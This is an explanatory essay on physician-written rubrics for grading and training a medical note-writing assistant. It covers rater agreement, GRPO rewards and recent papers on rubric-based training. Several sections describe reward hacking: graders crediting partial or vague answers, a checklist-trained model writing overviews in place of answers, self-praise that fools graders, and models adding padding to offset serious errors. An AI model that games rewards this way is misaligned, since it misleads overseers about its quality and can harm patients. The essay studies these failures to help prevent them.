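If two physicians each accept 80% of notes, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Chrome for Developers tells teams to keep revising the rubric until kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, reaches 0.61. These physicians would have to agree on about 87.5% of notes to reach that threshold.

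The guide's target kappa of 0.61 may be out of reach in medicine. HealthBench's physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases and chose "met" 77% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. The guide treats any score below its target as a sign that the rubric is too vague, but on HealthBench, missing information about the patient contributed more to disagreement than wording did. If a team keeps rewording its rubric when information is missing, it may reach the target only by making the rubric so narrow that it no longer tests what the physicians care about.

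Anthropic sets a similar standard for individual tasks, which need work if two domain experts wouldn't independently reach the same verdict. This is sensible for a flight-booking assistant, because the reservation either exists or doesn't. Applied strictly to HealthBench's consensus labels, the standard would require reworking more than a fifth of the cases. Some probably need it, but others may involve questions on which good physicians disagree, and a hospital should know how its assistant handles those.

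A majority vote also throws information away. Suppose two hospital specialists accept a note that omits the patient's smoking history, and a family doctor rejects it because she will be treating the patient for years. The majority label is "pass", and the engineers never learn that one group of readers needs something the others don't. HealthBench kept the individual physicians' verdicts, so later researchers could study where the disagreement came from. A team can do this without taking more of the experts' time by storing every label with its author and reason, and calculating the majority only when it needs a single answer.

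One expert is enough for an early version with obvious faults, or for a tool that serves a single department whose head is responsible for its standards. Several are worth paying for when a test will serve many hospitals or when a wrong verdict could let a dangerous error through. Teams between these cases can use a cheaper arrangement, in which the physician labels 100 notes and keeps the final say while a colleague independently judges 20 of them. At six minutes a note, this takes the colleague two hours. If the two disagree often, the team should find out why before the physician labels any more.

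## What happens to rubrics when models are trained on them and improve

Until now the physician's rubric has only measured the assistant. Once the hospital has agreed on a standard, the engineers can also use the rubric to train the assistant, and flaws in the rubric then do more harm. A missing criterion lets some bad notes pass a test, but in training it can lead the assistant to write more of them.

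### From rubric to reward

Suppose the engineers train the assistant on the consultation with the woman who stopped taking lisinopril. They repeat four steps:

1. The assistant writes several drafts of the note.
2. The automated grader answers yes or no to each criterion for each draft.
3. The scoring formula turns those answers into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training program adjusts the assistant so that drafts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

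A common method for the last step, GRPO, compares each draft only with the other drafts for the same prompt:

advantage = (the draft's reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Draft A scored 0.6, draft B 0.7, and draft C, with its invented penicillin allergy, 1.0. If a fourth draft, D, also scores 0.7, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1 for A, −0.33 for B and D, and +1.67 for C. Training therefore makes drafts like C more likely and drafts like B less likely, although the physician would choose B. If all the drafts had the same score, as often happens when scores bunch near the maximum, every advantage would be zero and the assistant would learn nothing from them.

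### Early results with rubric rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in separate experiments on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The instructions called for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, but the average was 7.5, so most rubrics must have been close to the minimum. Each criterion was essential, important, optional or a "pitfall" (an error to avoid). During training, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

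The team tried adding up the weights of the criteria, and also showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating worked better. It beat training on a rating without any rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%.)

A smaller experiment compared rubrics from different authors. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

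| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores are too close to rank, and the physicians' rubrics had an advantage because physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test. A physician might therefore contribute as much to training by writing an ideal answer, from which a model drafts criteria, as by writing the rubric. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers scored only 0.3 points higher than a rating that used the reference answer and no rubric. The paper describes this difference as significant, which is hard to believe.

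Models were less good at writing pitfall criteria, and removing all of them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating a model's most serious mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

The main weakness of these results is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. If the trained model had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts, its test score would have risen too.

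### Checklists compared with learned preferences

Labels can also supply a reward through a second model, called a reward model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with checklists for 130,000 user requests. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, read answers of varying quality to each request and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scored pairs of answers on each item, with help from small programs for requirements such as a minimum number of commas. A smaller model learned to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair. For comparison, the team trained the same smaller model on answers ranked by Skywork, a leading reward model.

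| Test | Before training | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all requirements met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench check whether an answer follows detailed instructions, which is what the checklists rewarded. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare answers to more general requests, and there the reward model did as well as the checklists or much better, so the paper's title claims too much.

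Skywork was also better at predicting which answer people prefer. On the harder chat pairs in RewardBench, a test for reward models, it was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklists. A reward can agree more closely with people's labels and still be worse at teaching a model to follow instructions. But this comparison is weak evidence about how experts should spend their time, because no expert wrote the checklists and Skywork was trained on general preferences. A fair test would have the same physicians spend equal hours writing rubrics and labeling preferences, then train one model on each.

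In early trials, the model trained with the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and stay on topic.

### When the grader gives credit too easily

Training makes whatever the grader rewards more common, including text that meets the wording of a criterion but not its substance. This is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require intent. For example, if a vague sentence about follow-up earns the same point as a specific date and is easier to produce, training will make vague sentences more common.

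In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini, the grader from the earlier study, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B grading its answers. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

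Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three outside graders rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, the share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end the outside graders rejected most of the apparent progress. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The model's HealthBench score fell as well. With the weaker grader, it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weaker grader's own scores kept rising until about the end of training, so they did not show this decline.

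The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In roughly a third of cases, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The physician can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting criteria that contain "and" and requiring explicit statements. For example, "the plan names the day or the symptoms that should bring the patient back" is harder to satisfy with an empty phrase than "the plan covers follow-up".

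Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. When the two likelihoods stopped converging, the outside graders' scores had usually stopped improving too. An engineer can run this check without using any of the physician's time, but it shows only when to stop training, and she still has to find out what went wrong.

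### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better grader cannot fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger grader. When the three outside models judged with the rubric, they picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they picked the answers from before training on 78.4%.

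The judges also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics' weighting explains much of this pattern, since about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Rubric authors can list what a good answer should include far more easily than all the ways an answer might mislead.

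HealthBench also puts about 76% of its weight on whether answers include particular content. In the same training run, the HealthBench score kept rising to the end, even though the judges without a rubric rated the answers as getting worse. A team that tests a rubric-trained model only with another rubric could easily miss the decline.

No physicians judged these answers, so the finding depends on other models' ratings. The researchers also ran each training set-up only once, and language models wrote the training rubrics. Rubrics by physicians might contain more warnings, although the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench still heavily favour inclusion.

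### Points that make up for a serious mistake

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar decline but attributes it to the scoring formula. When a score is a weighted sum, an answer that gets the most important decision wrong can recover the lost points with easy additions. For example, an answer that misjudges whether a child needs emergency care, a decision that takes a lot of clinical reasoning, could gain points for a reminder to drink water, which may take none.

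The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, and "appropriateness" is the score on its consensus criteria, which ask, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set was part of the training. A language model graded both, with these results:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
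|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating with the criteria in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. Changing the weights didn't help either.

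Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. In the running example, the physician could put the criteria on lisinopril and examination findings into an "accuracy" group worth 7 points, and those on smoking and follow-up into a "completeness" group worth 3. A draft gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Draft A then loses all 7 accuracy points because it fails the lisinopril criterion, so its score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while Draft B's score stays at 0.7.

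Draft C would still score 1.0, since no criterion mentions allergies. With a failure clause that fails the accuracy group whenever a note records medical history that nobody gave, draft C also drops to 0.3. The physician only has to know that invented history of any kind is unacceptable, and doesn't have to foresee an invented allergy.

Grouping weakens training when taken to its extreme. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, every answer within about two-thirds of the sets received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets.

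The paper calls the weighted sum "the weak point", but even the best version left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics omit important faults, may account for part of that gap. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can regain points by adding unnecessary material only if the rubric doesn't penalise that material.

The same model scored higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, when it was trained to imitate answers from the dataset that had supplied the rubrics, although it then did worse on two multiple-choice tests of medicine and science. But imitation isn't reliably better. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model to imitate expert answers, it scored 20.4% on HealthBench, below every rubric method they tried.

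The damage also depends on the task. For creative and other writing, two judges from different model families almost always preferred the answers from the model trained on the weighted sum. A hospital shouldn't assume that a reward that works for one kind of text is safe for another.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a model improves, the rubric has to separate answers that are all fairly good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why mistakes at the top matter most. In theory, the ideal result of training is a model that produces each answer with probability proportional to

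(the original model's probability of the answer) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Because the reward is in an exponent, high-scoring answers soon dominate. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The top tenth of the original model's answers then makes up 63% of what the trained model writes, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%.

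With a perfect reward, the trained model's average answer would be better than 90% of the original model's answers. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half of answers would hardly change that figure, but reversing its ranking of the better half would lower it to about 60%. The physician's time is therefore better spent on two good drafts that are hard to rank than on explaining what is wrong with a terrible one.

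*Chasing the Tail* turns this into a procedure. The team collects strong answers to a prompt, scores them with the current rubric and takes the top two. GPT-4.1 then identifies how the two differ and adds or revises criteria to capture the difference. In one medical case, two answers had tied, though only one stated that urgent brain imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. A new criterion requiring that statement broke the tie.

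On health prompts, a model trained on first-draft rubrics beat a fixed competitor 21.7% of the time. Revising the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, and with one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%. Four pairs from a varied set of excellent answers raised it to 34.4%. The better rubrics also delayed the point at which further training made answers worse, but did not prevent the decline.

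When both answers came from a strong model, even the revised rubrics picked the one GPT-4.1 preferred less than half the time, counting ties as errors. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged most of the results, so the experiment tests how well a rubric captures that model's preferences. In medicine, a physician would have to say which of the two answers is better and why.

### Adding criteria during training

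Experts who write a rubric before training can't anticipate every habit the model will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes self-praise in model answers, such as a statement that the advice below is the most relevant. Some graders believed these statements, which no physician would think to forbid in advance.

Throughout training, their method compares the model's new answers with ones from an earlier version. For each prompt, o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers, looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new criteria. The team started from human-written rubrics and trained one model on general requests and another on expert-written science and mathematics problems.

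| Reward | Score on expert rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Model-written rubrics | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of the nine measures in the study. This differs from the near tie in *Rubrics as Rewards*, probably because the best model-written rubrics there drew on reference answers. Fixed human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 16 points, but the whole gain disappeared after adjusting for length (last column). Adding criteria during training recovered only a small part of that gain.

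Some of the new criteria penalised excessive detail, which the original authors had rarely thought to do. But o3-mini determined which differences mattered. If the assistant began to write shorter notes, o3-mini might reward brevity even when the notes left out something the physician needs. Instead of reading every pair, she could review the most frequent new criteria once a week, which would take far less time.

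Other methods make a rubric harder to exploit but add no new information about what experts want. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. Neither method would reveal that invented allergies are dangerous if the rubric's author had not considered them.

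Writing a separate rubric for each prompt can make a grader less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could choose the best answer to each prompt in RewardBench 2. The model was right 57% of the time with no rubric and 51% with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone. In a sample of its errors, the most common faults were missing criteria and criteria that were too rigid.

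The researchers then gave a stronger model 100 cases with known best answers from each subject area. For each area, the model wrote one general guide on how to compare answers and what to prioritize. With these guides, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 70%. At six minutes a case, the physician could label 100 cases in ten hours. One guide is also easier to keep up to date than hundreds of separate rubrics, though these tests didn't measure how well it works as a reward.

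### When physicians could no longer improve the answers

Rubric writers also need to know what a better answer would look like. OpenAI tested this in 2025 while building HealthBench, by asking physicians to write their own answers to some of the conversations. Physicians who worked without a model's help scored lower than the models. Those who started from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from answers by its April 2025 models did not.

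Both generations of models are now out of date, but the change took only seven months. It suggests that paying physicians to rewrite a strong model's answers may no longer produce better training examples. Physicians may still have been able to recognise a better answer, since HealthBench's rubrics did the scoring. Three-quarters of the rubrics' weight was on including things, so a physician who cut a long answer down to the one instruction that mattered could easily have lost points. OpenAI has since begun to penalise longer answers on HealthBench, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

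Judging a note is usually easier than writing one, but it gets harder when a mistake is subtle or when checking it takes knowledge the physician doesn't have. Automated graders may not solve this, because a grader no better than the assistant can at most halve the number of labels needed from the physician.

### Where expert judgement still adds something

During training, the physician helps most by looking for faults that nobody has written down, so she should judge some notes without the rubric. The engineers could give her 50 pairs of notes, each with one from before training and one from after, unlabeled and in random order. At ten minutes a pair, this takes a little over eight hours. If the rubric score has risen but she prefers the older note in 33 or more pairs, the result is unlikely to be chance, and the team should stop and find out what has changed.

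She should do this early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical models to track the decline, and appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. A check at the end would have found the drop only after the team had paid for the whole run.

Someone also has to decide which qualities of a note can be traded off against each other. For example, a longer note may be more complete but take a busy colleague longer to read. A model can propose a balance, but the hospital is responsible for the consequences. The physician can write these decisions into the rubric by choosing which criteria go in an all-or-nothing group. In the experiments, this worked better than adjusting weights.

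Having the expert compare the best notes side by side becomes more valuable as the assistant improves, because rubrics rank those notes least reliably. The engineers can turn her reasons for preferring one note into new criteria and test them on other notes.

Finally, a language model can help her check notes that are too long or too technical to review unaided. It could list possible errors in a note and quote the relevant line of the transcript for each. For draft C, it would flag a penicillin allergy that isn't in the transcript, which she could confirm by searching the transcript for "penicillin". This works less well for questions of judgement, such as whether the plan is too cautious, because no single line settles them.

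The expert may check only what the model lists, which is also a risk with model-written rubrics. If a test with planted errors shows that she misses more of the unlisted errors when she has the list, she should read each note before opening the list.
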